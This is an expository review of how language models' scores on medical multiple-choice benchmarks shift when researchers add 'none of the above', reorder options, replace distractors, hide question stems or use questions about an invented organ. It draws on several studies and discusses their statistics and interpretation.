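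| Model | MedQA, key listed | MedQA, NOTA | JAMA, key listed | JAMA, NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 51.0% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 29.8% | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 26.5% | 61.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6% | 13.1% | 58.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 65.0% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Mean of 17 models | 57.4% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 26.0% |

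GPT-4o lost 34.5 points on MedQA, close to the 36.8 it lost in the Stanford study. GPT-5.2 lost 25.5. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, which are not in the table.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of distractors. GPT-5.2 answered 92.0% of MedQA questions correctly with one distractor beside NOTA, and 65.0% with four. If each distractor independently had the same 8% chance of misleading it, the score with four would be 0.92 to the fourth power, or about 72%. Extra opportunities for error would then account for more than two thirds of the 27-point decline. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 40%, but the actual score was 51%. When the correct answer was listed, adding distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 5 points and GPT-4o's by 8.

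Asking models to reason step by step raised the average NOTA score on MedQA by only 4.0 points when there were three distractors. The models in this study were mostly small and mostly not reasoning models, so this doesn't conflict with the strong results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

### Reluctance to choose NOTA

A model that couldn't tell whether the distractors were wrong would guess, picking NOTA about 20% of the time on the five-option MedQA questions. Gemma 3 27B picked it only 13.1% of the time, although it answered 64.6% of the original questions correctly. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found an even lower score for GPT-3.5, 9% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. They suggest that models have learned from their training data that "none of the others" is seldom the right answer. That would also be a shortcut, but a different one from remembering the answers to particular questions.

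Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite tendency. Guo and colleagues write that every model's accuracy fell on every question set, but their tables show Llama scoring higher on MedQA with NOTA than when the correct answer was listed. Its score with NOTA matched GPT-5.2's 65.0%, although it answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly. The two models are unlikely to be equally good at ruling out diseases, so Llama may simply choose NOTA more often.

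A control test can separate the effect of making NOTA the correct answer from the effect of including it as an option. Tam and colleagues ran 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions. Mean accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when NOTA replaced the correct answer, and 67.4% when it replaced a wrong answer. Including NOTA as a wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 39 when it was the correct answer.

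The 6-point drop is evidence that the models didn't avoid NOTA completely. A model that never chose NOTA should do slightly better when NOTA replaces a wrong option, because there is one fewer wrong answer it might choose. All 28 models did slightly worse, so they probably chose NOTA by mistake sometimes.

Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on questions where NOTA was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a distractor, using answers that the model itself had generated. Its accuracy with NOTA as the correct answer rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. The training can't have taught it many new facts, so much of the original failure must have come from a habit in how it answered questions. Part of the improvement came from choosing NOTA more readily, since accuracy with NOTA as a distractor dropped from 64.1% to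 54.7%. But the gain was about three times the loss, which suggests that the model also became better at recognizing when NOTA was correct.

The wording of the replacement option also matters. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.6% when the replacement read "Answer not found" and 47.6% when it read "None of the above". Guo and colleagues found a larger effect on the JAMA cases. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, but "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. They argue that pattern matching can't be the whole explanation, because the correct answer was missing in all three versions and only the replacement differed. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of Bedi and colleagues' interpretation, but the three options aren't equivalent, because a model that has worked out the right treatment and finds that it isn't listed has no reason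 to answer "I don't know".

Clear instructions help too. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from mathematics questions, let models abstain and deducted a point for each wrong choice. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong option on 31.2% of these questions when the instructions mentioned only the penalty, but on 9.1% once the instructions said that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

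None of the medical studies measured how often models choose NOTA when it is wrong, so they can't separate good judgement from a preference for or against the option. *DialToM* (2026), which tests how well models predict the way conversations develop, did measure this. The five models it tested chose NOTA in 53% to 99% of the cases where it was correct and in at most 11% of the cases where it was wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) similarly presents each of its Arctic science questions in two versions, one with the correct answer listed and one without, and lets the model abstain in both.

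### Second-best answers

Many medical questions ask for the best option, not the only true one. If the best option is removed, the second best may become a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of choosing a cannula, the thin tube that goes into a vein, from sizes 18, 20, 22 and 24. Without the ideal size, a nurse would use the next size along, so "None of the above" would be a strange answer. Another of their examples asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and without it "an embryo" is a natural second choice.

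*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* advises exam writers against using "none of the above" in questions that require judgement, where the options aren't absolutely true or false. The "Reassurance" question may be one of these. Reassuring a patient is a management decision, and a cautious doctor might accept a harmless extra test as the best remaining option.

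*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) argues that models may choose the least incorrect option instead of one that is correct in its own right. The paper treats this as a weakness, and it usually leads to an error when NOTA is one of the options. But best-answer exams also ask candidates to choose the least incorrect option.

The clinician who reviewed Bedi and colleagues' 100 altered questions rejected 32 of them, which gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. Guo and colleagues don't describe a similar review. If 32% of their MedQA questions were also unsuitable, a model with perfect medical knowledge that chose the runner-up on every one of them would score 68%. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0%. It scored 74.0% with three distractors, so it can't have missed 32% of the questions for this reason, but faulty questions could still explain much of its drop in score.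 The JAMA cases are especially open to this objection because they all ask "What would you do next?"

Some doubt also remains about the Stanford study, despite the clinician's review. One person checked the questions, aiming to confirm that NOTA was correct. A doctor who saw only the altered version might have found more of the remaining options acceptable.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because a sum has a definite answer and a near miss is wrong. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics and 61% in questions about human ageing. Kim and Jung found that recent models still made the error in mathematics, on questions they had reliably solved and with clear instructions that the answer might be missing. GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time. Ignorance and defensible second-best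 answers explain few of these errors, so some of the weakness is real.

GPT-5-mini's rate was 12.8% in mathematics and 42.2% in a mixed set of MMLU subjects. The mixed set should have been easier in one respect, because it left only three wrong options to reject, compared with nine in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that NOTA questions cause more trouble where answers depend on judgement, as they often do in medicine.

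### How students handle NOTA

Students find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of such tests, concludes that adding the option makes questions harder, and notes that virtually all published experiments show the same effect. In *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, Klapproth compared three versions of a test on 128 students, with "none of the above" as the correct answer, as a wrong answer or absent. The option made the test harder without significantly changing its reliability or how well it separated strong students from weak ones.

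The students in the 2014 experiment lost 19.6 points, or about a third of their original score. In the Stanford study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost a smaller share, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a similar share, and the other three models lost a larger one. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the students started from a much lower score. But it undermines the assumption that the change shouldn't affect a test-taker who reasons.

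People may fail for different reasons than models, though. The dissertation *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses* cites experiments in which students tended to choose NOTA more often when it was wrong. Researchers suspect that students generally favor the option, whereas many models seem to avoid it.

Students can also earn the point without knowing the answer. Someone who is sure that the man's symptoms aren't due to lupus, tuberculosis or syphilis can choose NOTA without having thought of chlamydia. A correct response shows that the test-taker ruled out three diseases, which is useful knowledge, but not that they could make the diagnosis. This is one reason advice to exam writers is divided. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "none of the above" among the flaws that make questions harder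 than intended. Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015), in *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, note that some guides recommend it and that experiments have given mixed results.

None of the medical studies gave doctors or students the same altered questions. Wang and colleagues explain that they didn't because NOTA was correct in all 100 of their questions. A person would soon notice this, but the models couldn't because they saw each question separately. A fair comparison would mix questions in which NOTA is correct with others in which it is a distractor, so that neither people nor models could do well by always choosing or always avoiding it.

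## Reordering the options and replacing the wrong ones

Reordering the options is a smaller change than adding "None of the other answers", and it shouldn't affect a test-taker who knows the material. Many early language models changed their answers anyway. Stronger models now change few of their answers when the order changes, but some small ones still change a quarter or more. Replacing the wrong options has larger effects, and on questions that depend on an image it gives better evidence of a shortcut than reordering does.

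### Letter bias and position bias

A model can favour an option for reasons unrelated to medicine. It may tend to choose a label such as "A", whatever text follows it (letter bias), or a place in the list, such as the last one (position bias). An ordinary exam question can't separate the two biases because A always comes first.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on general rather than medical questions. They first moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% (always D) to 74.2% (always C). When the correct answer was always A, Llama 30B scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had led it by 14 points on the original questions.

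They then scrambled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, but the models' uneven treatment of the letters hardly changed. When the researchers removed the labels and had the models choose an option by its text, most of the unevenness disappeared. They concluded that letter bias was the main cause. Position bias was less regular, and some models, including Llama 30B, still markedly preferred certain positions without any labels.

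Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled didn't reduce the problem, and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly. Removing the option labels usually lowered accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues don't recommend it as a remedy.

### Measuring the bias

Counting how often a model picks each letter is a misleading measure of bias when the correct answers are unevenly spread. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers chose D on 22 of 50 questions. When the system voted over several orderings of the options, it got 46 questions right and still chose D 20 times. At most four of those 20 choices were wrong, so D was the correct answer to at least 16 questions. An even spread would give 12 or 13, so some of the apparent bias towards D came from answering correctly.

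Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, those whose correct answer is B, and so on. They measure the bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies, which is zero for a model that does equally well on every letter. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 with no labels.

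Many studies compare only total accuracy before and after shuffling the options, which can miss position bias. A model that always answers A scores about 25% on four-option questions in any random order. A better measure is consistency, the share of questions on which the model chooses the same option text in every ordering. A model that always answers A would score badly on it.

Shuffling the options can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study using a law exam, small models changed their answers on 25% to 30% of questions after a shuffle, but their accuracy stayed about the same because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The strongest models changed only 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers. The researchers attribute the small models' changes to randomness rather than to a preference for particular positions.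 Asking the same questions twice in the same order is a useful control, because some answers may change even without a shuffle.

A model's consistency score also depends on how many orderings the researchers try. Four options have 24 possible orderings and five have 120, so most studies try only a few. Each extra ordering gives the model another chance to change its answer, so a score based on five orderings will be lower than one based on two.

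### Averaging over orderings

Suppose a model has narrowed the options for the man with pain on urination to chlamydia and syphilis. Based on content alone, it would give chlamydia a probability of 60% and syphilis 40%. But it is also biased toward the letter A over B by 70 to 30. Zheng and colleagues assume that the two influences multiply. If chlamydia is option A and syphilis is B, the weights are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for chlamydia and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for syphilis. If they are swapped, the weights are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for chlamydia and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for syphilis. Dividing each weight by the total for its ordering gives the probabilities below.

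| Ordering | Chlamydia | Syphilis |
|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia is A | 78% | 22% |
| Syphilis is A | 39% | 61% |
| Average | 58% | 42% |

The model picks A both times, so its answer changes with the order. The average favours chlamydia because each disease has had the preferred letter once. With four options, four orderings are enough, each shifting the list by one place so that every option appears once at every letter. Because the letters stay in their usual places, every option also appears once in every position, which cancels position bias too.

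Running every question four times takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's letter preference from as little as 5% of the questions, then divide it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. They average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the orderings. Because each option appears under every letter, the effect of the content cancels out, leaving only the letter preference. In the example, this recovers the 70 to 30 split exactly.

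Researchers often can't see a commercial model's probabilities, so they instead ask the question with the options in several orders and take the most common answer. The example would produce a tie, so this method needs more orderings or a rule for ties. The system in *PageRecall* kept its original answer if the three votes were for three different options. Voting raised its score from 42 to 46 out of 50, and each of the four changes was decided by two votes to one.

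Some published medical scores already include this correction. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* explains that the prompting method Medprompt shuffles the options between repeated attempts at a question and takes a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging usually raised accuracy a little. A score obtained this way may therefore be higher than a user would get by asking once.

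### Results on medical questions

The order of the options can still strongly affect a medical model's answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a model that gave the same answer in all five orderings on only 23.4% of questions. When the prompt included worked examples and asked for an immediate answer, the model chose A 76% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

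A model can be fully consistent on only 23.4% of questions and still keep its answer most of the time when the options are reordered. One that kept its first answer 70% of the time in each of four further orderings, independently, would be fully consistent on about 24% of questions. Guessing among four options would give less than 1%. The tested model was using the content of the options, but on many questions its preference was weak enough that reordering them changed its answer.

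*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling the options had almost no effect on accuracy. DeepSeek V3's average over six medical question sets went from 66.7% to 67.0%, and that of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B went from 47.1% to 47.8%. These results are compatible with the low consistency above, because average accuracy reflects only the net change in correct answers, not how many answers changed.

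Cocchieri and colleagues moved the correct answer to D in every question because D was its least common position in their sets. In other versions, they removed the option letters or replaced them with Roman numerals. When a model gave a different answer in only one of the seven versions, the cause was usually a more drastic change, such as adding a "none of the above" option or removing the options altogether. Order and labels seem to be a minor source of error, at least for the larger models.

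Shuffling can also guard against contamination. Wang and colleagues had already published their 100 radiotherapy questions and couldn't tell which models had trained on them, so they made five shuffled versions of the exam. Shuffling prevents a model from relying on a memorised answer letter, such as C for question 12, but a model that has memorised the wording of the answer can still recognise it.

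### The Microsoft study

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research reordered the options and replaced the distractors in questions with images. They tested GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. They used the 175 NEJM Image Challenge questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the picture. One question is "What is the diagnosis?", with the options carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis (the correct answer), endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. The researchers prompted the models to reply only with the letter and text of an option.

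The team ran each test with and without the image. They left DeepSeek-VL2 out of the reordering test because its output was consistently meaningless. The percentages below come from the study's 2025 preprint, which the team later revised.

| Model | No image, original order | No image, reordered | With image, original order | With image, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
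| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 46.3% | 46.9% |

Gu and colleagues write that accuracy without the image fell for every model, but o4-mini's score didn't change. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without the image, so its fall from six correct answers to one is weak evidence about the effect of reordering the options. The researchers interpret the falls in the other three models as a sign that those models relied on the position of the answer. They suggest that the image provides a steadier signal, which would explain why the scores with images held up.

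### Why the reordering result is weak

Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of 175 questions correctly before the options were reordered and 56 after. With the image, it answered eight more correctly after reordering. The 95% confidence interval around its original score without the image, 37.7%, runs from about 31% to 45%, which includes the 32% it scored after reordering.

McNemar's test would be more sensitive, but it needs the number of answers that changed in each direction, which the study doesn't report. A net loss of ten would be significant if 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, but not if the counts were 20 and 10. Without the image, GPT-5 was largely guessing, so many answers could have changed. If its guesses had been independent between runs, each with about a 35% chance of being right, the total would typically have differed by about nine questions.

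Three models got worse together, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. But in the examples Gu and colleagues print, every model received the options in the same shuffled order. If that was true of the whole test, one unlucky order could have hurt several models at once. Repeating the test with many random orders would be an easy way to check.

Letter bias is also a weak explanation for a lower score after shuffling. Gu and colleagues note that the correct answers were already spread about evenly over the five letters. A model with a fixed preference for one letter would therefore gain about as many points as it lost from a random shuffle. Memory of the original questions might explain a fall, because the printed examples list their options alphabetically and a shuffled list would look less like anything in the training data.

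In those examples, the models also chose the same diagnosis more often than the same letter. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose dermatomyositis when it was option B, and chose it again when it moved to E. Across three questions, these models and o3 kept the same diagnosis in 10 of 12 cases. The examples were selected as illustrations and can't represent all 175 questions, but a strong bias toward particular letters should have been more visible in them.

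The law exam study tested whether order makes no difference by using equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a given limit. This is better than relying on a nonsignificant result, which may only mean that the sample was too small. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within 2 points of their original accuracy in every section tested. This is good evidence against a large order effect in these models when they have the information they need, but weaker evidence of how they guess when that information is missing.

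### Replacing the distractors

In their next test, Gu and colleagues left the correct answer in place and replaced one, two, three or all four distractors with random options from other NEJM questions. A question about a skin disease might offer a brain malformation and a bowel disorder as alternatives. In another version, they replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown". The table leaves out GPT-4o's scores without the image, which never exceeded 5%.

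| Model | Image | Original | "Unknown" | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | 4 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 37.7% | 42.9% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.1% | 45.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| o3 | No | 37.7% | 34.3% | 29.7% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | No | 33.7% | 42.3% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 66.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
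| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 67.4% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 82.3% | 92.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 61.7% | 67.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 58.9% | 61.1% | 62.4% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.3% | 53.7% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 65.1% | 84.0% |

Without the image, all four models' accuracy fell to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing, once the original distractors were replaced. These drops were much larger than those in the reordering test. GPT-5 answered 31 fewer questions correctly, a net loss that would be significant however many answers changed in each direction. The same is true of the other three models' losses.

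The question and its correct answer, dermatomyositis, were unchanged. If the question's wording had pointed to dermatomyositis, the models should have kept choosing it. The same is true if they simply favoured diseases that are often correct in NEJM questions, because most of the replacements were presumably wrong answers in their original questions. Neither the wording nor such a preference seems to have helped much. The models had scored above chance because of links between the question and its original options, which the replacements broke.

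Those links could come from hints in the options or from memorised questions. Examiners choose distractors that resemble the correct answer, so the options can hint at what the missing picture shows. Lichen planus and porphyria both affect the skin, which suggests a photograph of skin and makes dermatomyositis a reasonable guess. But "What is the diagnosis?" could belong to hundreds of questions, so a model that had seen this one in training could recognise it only by its options. Replacing the options would remove both the hints and the means of recognition, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered.

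Gu and colleagues also suggest that a single familiar distractor can be enough for a model to guess correctly, but the evidence for this is thin. When three distractors were replaced and one was left, models scored between 21.1% and 26.9% without the image, and only Gemini's score was distinguishable from chance, by a small margin.

With the image, scores rose as the distractors became less relevant. A sound test-taker would improve too, since anyone who can see a rash can reject a brain malformation. The rise is also evidence that the models were using the pictures. The image added 28.6 points to GPT-5's score with the original options and 70.9 points with four unrelated ones. But telling a skin photograph from a brain scan takes little diagnostic skill. GPT-5's 90.9% with unrelated options therefore shows that it could match a picture to the right general kind of disease, while its 66.3%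 with the original options is a better guide to how well it separates similar diseases.

### The "Unknown" option

A doctor who can't see the image should choose "Unknown" if it is an option, but the models seem to have rarely done so. Gu and colleagues report that adding this option raised every model's score without the image by 5 to 8 points, and conclude that the models treated it as a weak distractor. But their table shows a rise of 5.1 points for GPT-5, 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and only 1.1 for GPT-4o, and a fall of 3.4 for o3.

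The conclusion fits the three larger gains. If GPT-5 had ignored "Unknown" and spread the answers it had given to the missing distractor across the remaining options, in proportion to how often it had chosen each, its score would have risen from 37.7% to about 45%, close to the 42.9% it achieved. The same calculation gives about 44% for Gemini, which scored 45.7%, and about 40% for o4-mini, which scored 42.3%.

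o3's fall was only six questions and could be chance. It could also mean that o3 sometimes chose "Unknown", which would be the more sensible answer but would lose the point, because the table counts only the original diagnosis as correct. Gu and colleagues don't report how often each model chose "Unknown". In the three examples they print, o3 named a disease each time, while GPT-4o chose "Unknown" once and otherwise declined to answer. The instruction to reply only with an option may have discouraged the others from admitting that they couldn't see a picture.

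### Harder distractors

Researchers can also make the wrong options more tempting. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* used a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, to find wrong answers closely related to the right one. A language model then turned these into new wrong options. DeepSeek V3's average score fell from 66.7% to 57.1% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 47.1% to 37.0%. Wrong options that a language model wrote without the graph lowered the scores less, to 59.2% and 42.2%.

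These falls of about 10 points show how much a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options. A model that can tell chlamydia from lupus may still confuse it with another infection that causes the same symptoms. The falls aren't evidence of shortcuts, because wrong options closer to the correct answer take finer knowledge to rule out, and some of the generated options may be defensible answers.

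## Hiding the question and showing only the options

When the Microsoft team replaced the wrong options in the NEJM questions, models that couldn't see the image fell to chance, so the original options must have been helping them. A more direct way to measure that help is to delete the question text and show a model only the options. A test-taker who sees four diseases and no information about the patient has no medical grounds for choosing between them and should score at chance. Any higher score must come from the options themselves or from memory of the question.

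### What options can give away

Suppose a question has lost its stem and only these options remain:

- A. Iron deficiency from a slowly bleeding tumour in the right side of the colon
- B. Iron deficiency from a poor diet
- C. Vitamin B12 deficiency
- D. Sideroblastic anaemia

Option A is the best guess. It is the longest, and question writers often add detail to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it. It is also the most specific, giving a cause and a location. It overlaps with B, as tends to happen when a writer creates a wrong option by changing one part of the correct answer. Iron deficiency is also the most common cause of anaemia, while sideroblastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow can't use iron properly, is rare.

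A doctor could also work backwards from the options, guessing roughly what the question was and then answering it. All four options are causes of anaemia, and an older patient with unexplained tiredness and a hidden bowel tumour is a stock exam case. This takes medical knowledge, unlike picking the longest option, but the answer still isn't based on the patient in the stem.

Exam writers have known about such cues for a long time. *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs* (Nguyen, 2026) lists weak distractors and convergence errors, where the correct answer shares the most elements with the other options, among the classic flaws. Some exam formats have options that overlap by design. The Polish medical exams include questions whose options are combinations of numbered statements, so a candidate who is sure that one statement is false can cross out every option containing it. Lasik and colleagues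 rewrote these questions so that models had to list the true statements themselves.

### How models use bare options

The options-only test for large language models comes from research on general questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from three question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a set of four-option questions about everyday situations. People had written its correct answers and a language model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

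The researchers also had models judge each option separately as true or false. The models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, both on school science questions and on MMLU. They were therefore comparing options as well as reacting to individual phrases.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) later examined the reasoning that models write when they see only the options. All twelve models tested scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine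 with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

Many of the written explanations described sounder methods, such as recalling facts, ruling out options that were false in themselves or trying to guess the missing question. On the science questions, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer, so the researchers treat it only as soft evidence. Still, their results suggest that a good options-only score doesn't necessarily come from crude tricks.

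### Masking the stem in FreeMedQA

In the FreeMedQA study, Singh and colleagues applied the test to medical questions. They tested the same three models in both formats, hiding more and more of each stem until none of it was visible. With the whole stem hidden, the models' multiple-choice accuracy averaged 6.70 percentage points above chance (p = 0.002), and GPT-4o scored 37.34%.

If the questions had four options, chance was 25%. GPT-4o scored about 12 points above chance, and the other two models averaged about 4 points above chance. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o's score is about 0.16, equivalent to a test-taker picking out the correct answer to 16% of the questions from the options and guessing blindly on the rest.

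Open-ended accuracy at the same point was near zero for all three models, as expected when a model sees neither the stem nor the options. This confirms that the correct multiple-choice answers depended on seeing the options.

A model may be able to guess an answer from the options and also work it out from the stem, so these results don't mean that cues in the options added 12 points to GPT-4o's ordinary score. Suppose a model can solve 80% of questions by reading them and guesses on the rest. Random guessing adds 5 points, for a total of 85%. Guessing with GPT-4o's options-only accuracy adds about 7.5 points, so the cues add only about 2.5. A model that can solve 40% of the questions would gain about 7 points from the cues. This calculation assumes that cues work as well on the questions a model can't solve as on the rest, but it suggests that they matter less as models improve.

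### Rebuilding the hidden question

Nananukul and Kejriwal reversed their open-ended test by showing the same twelve models only the options from the same 2,576 questions and asking them to write each missing question. They told the models whether the options came from a licensing or an entrance exam, but not the topic, and asked for a minimal stem without invented patient details. The same AI judge then decided whether each new question tested the same thing as the original.

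The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. The table shows how accurate six of the twelve models were on the questions they could and couldn't rebuild, first with the options listed and then in the open-ended format.

| Model | Questions rebuilt | With options: rebuilt | With options: not rebuilt | Open-ended: rebuilt | Open-ended: not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 68.1% | 58.1% |
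| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 74.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 70.7% | 57.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 66.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 43.1% | 28.8% |
| Mean of 12 models | 18.0% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 62.9% | 48.4% |

All twelve models did better on the questions they could rebuild, by a mean of 7.4 points with options and 14.5 points without. The gap is smaller with options partly because multiple-choice scores are close to 100% and have little room to rise. The mean scores imply that the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about 1.8 times as high on rebuilt questions in both formats.

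Questions that the models could not rebuild from the options made up most of their correct answers, about 72% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity with the questions raises the score slightly but doesn't account for most of it. This conclusion depends on rebuilding being a good sign of familiarity. A model might remember the answer to a question when it sees the stem and still be unable to produce the stem from four options, so failing to rebuild a question doesn't show that it was new to the model.

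### Memory or inference

Rebuilding a question from its options doesn't show that the model had seen it before. A medical student given only chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis might guess that the question asks for the cause of genital or urinary symptoms. The prompt asked for a minimal stem, so a rebuilt question only had to test the same knowledge and didn't need to mention the 27-year-old man or his trip.

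Two AI raters, both Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. Both concluded that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and that 10 tested something different from the original. Neither found a distinctive detail that could only have come from memorizing the original. But the prompt required the models to leave out patient details, where memorization would have been easiest to spot.

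Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran what they call a negative control with newly written questions, but it tested the judge. An AI model wrote paraphrases of 120 exam questions, along with short restatements and short questions about different facts. The judge accepted 119 of the 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. On a wider set of pairs, it agreed with independent AI raters 93.3% of the time. So the judge was fairly accurate, but the control doesn't show how often a model can rebuild a question it has never seen. If models could also rebuild a quarter of new questions, the 25% figure wouldn't be evidence of memory.

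The gap in accuracy could also arise without memorization, because a question about a famous disease with a distinctive set of options is probably easier both to answer and to rebuild. To check this, the researchers compared different models on the same question. If memory of particular questions caused the gap, a model that could rebuild a question should have been more likely to answer it correctly than a model that couldn't. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that could rebuild the question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The gap therefore seems to reflect differences between questions. This comparison would miss contamination that affected all the models equally, which is possible because they probably learned from many of the same websites.

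Another comparison used the questions that only the larger of two models from the same developer answered correctly. If memorization explained the larger model's lead, it should have rebuilt these questions more often than its other questions. Its rate was instead lower by an average of 6.5 points. However, these questions were harder, and harder questions may be more difficult to rebuild even for a model trained on them.

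### An exam about an invented organ

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested models on invented facts so that they could not answer from memory. A doctor wrote a short description of an imaginary organ called the Glianorex, covering its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, first drafting a table of contents and then writing each subsection separately. From these subsections, the same two models wrote 488 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam and translated them into French.

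The team then tested fourteen models that had not been trained on the textbooks. The models averaged 63.8%, with 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. Two doctors who had recently taken part of the US licensing exam answered a random sample of 100 English questions, and each got 27 right, about what guessing would give. Both said they had to guess because the questions relied so heavily on invented terms. Even so, they rated the quality of the questions at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7.

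To find out how much the options contributed, the researchers ran another model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without the question stems. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone, so it could get nearly half of its 45 percentage points above chance without reading the question. The rest depended on the stem, perhaps because words in it matched one of the options or because general medical reasoning carried over to the invented organ.

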